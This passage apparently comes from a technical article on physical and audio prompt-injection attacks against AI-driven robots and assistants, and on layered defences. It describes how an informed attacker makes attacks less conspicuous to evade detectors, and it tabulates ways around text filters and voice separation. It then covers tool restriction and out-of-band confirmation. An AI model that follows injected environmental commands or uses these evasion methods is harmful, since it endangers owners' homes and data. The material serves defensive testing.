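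The team then redesigned the attack to draw less attention. The attack's success fell by no more than 10 points, but the detector's recall dropped to 69%, and 90% of its alarms were correct. Suppose the original attack works 90% of the time and the weaker one 80%. If detection is independent of success, the attacker gets through unnoticed in

$$0.90 \times 0.07 \approx 6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80 \times 0.31 \approx 25\%$$

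of attempts. The weaker attack is four times as useful to an attacker who knows about the detector.

### Retesting against someone who knows the defence

An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the calculation. If $D$ is the detector's suspicion, the search for a signal $s$ becomes

$$\max_{s}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x,s))\big) - \lambda\,D\big(T(x,s)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much attack strength the attacker will give up to avoid notice. A detector that looks excellent against old attacks may have learned a habit of those attacks that costs little to drop. Seferis and colleagues write that researchers have broken most defences without a certificate, and the adversarial clothing that defeated several protected person detectors is a physical example.

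No one has published results for the text filter or the voice separation against such an attacker. A tester can start with the changes in this table, which are based on how each defence works.

| Defence | What an informed attacker would change |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Use a kind of disturbance missing from the training data |
| Certified masking | Use a larger patch, or two patches |
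| Text filter | Use lettering that the model reads better than the filter does, or a false statement instead of an order |
| Voice separation | Use the owner's recorded or cloned voice |
| Attention monitoring | Make the attack weaker but less conspicuous |

The tester should have the defence's code and settings, and enough time to adapt. A good report gives the success rate before and after the redesign, as Chen and colleagues did. Certified defences don't need a new search within their stated limits, but someone still has to check that real patches stay within them.

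### Limiting what a misled model can do

The remaining protection is for cases where the model has already accepted a false command. Its first rule is to treat text and sound from the surroundings as data rather than instructions. A robot may use a note on a table to learn what is in a box, but the note must not change the robot's task. Warning prompts barely help, so ordinary software outside the model has to enforce the rule by checking each action against what the user asked for.

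Separating trusted commands from untrusted input is harder with speech, because the owner's commands and the attacker's arrive through the same microphone. The software can treat everything in an uploaded recording as data rather than commands. For live speech, it needs other evidence of who is speaking, such as a button press, and even then a second voice may be mixed in with the owner's.

Restricting an assistant's tools reduces the damage further. An assistant transcribing a meeting doesn't need to read the calendar or send email, so the software can block both until it finishes. A rule against emailing new addresses would also have stopped AudioHijack's theft of calendar entries, even if the software detected nothing unusual in the sound.

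Before taking an action that could do serious harm or is hard to undo, the system should ask for confirmation through a channel the attacker can't reach, such as the owner's phone. The model must not write the confirmation message, because a hijacked model could disguise a request to unlock the door as something harmless. The lock's own software should write the message and state the action in it. These requests also have to be rare, since someone who approves twenty a day will soon approve one they should have refused.

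A system that controls physical movement needs a safe way to stop. Suppose a robot's two cameras normally disagree about an object's position in 1% of frames, at ten frames a second. Stopping at every disagreement would mean 360 stops an hour. Stopping only after three in a row reduces that to about one every 28 hours if the errors are independent, which real ones often aren't. It also delays the stop by roughly 0.3 seconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 15 centimetres. Limits on speed and force should therefore always apply, even when the cameras agree, because one signal may have fooled both.

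Stopping isn't always safe. A drone has to land first, and a car on a motorway has to reach the hard shoulder. An attacker can also trigger stops, so a warehouse that uses robots needs a person who can inspect a stopped robot and restart it.

### A false command that opens no door

Suppose the home robot's owner asks about the weather while someone outside an open window plays a recorded order, in a foreign language, to unlock the front door.

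| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Microphone | It records both voices accurately |
| Voice separation | It misses the second voice |
| Model | It accepts the order and requests the unlocking tool |
| Tool software | It finds that unlocking always needs approval, and sends "Unlock front door?" to the owner's phone |
| Owner | They didn't ask for this, so they decline |
| Lock | It stays closed, and the system saves the recording |

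By the measure that most of these studies use, the attack succeeded, because the model followed the attacker. But the door stayed shut.

The arrangement isn't perfect. Take the 29% success rate that remained for foreign-language commands after voice separation, and assume the owner approves 2% of false requests by mistake. Each attempt then opens the door with a probability of

$$0.29 \times 0.02 \approx 0.6\%.$$

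Ten attempts would raise the risk to about 6%. If the software refuses all spoken unlocking requests for the rest of the day after two attempts, the risk stays near 1%. This works only if the software also counts attempts the owner never replied to.

A tester can check most of this without a loudspeaker by sending the false request directly to the tool software as if the model had made it. If the door opens, the product is unsafe no matter how well its detectors work. The tester should then try every other tool the model can reach, including the one that changes the approval settings.
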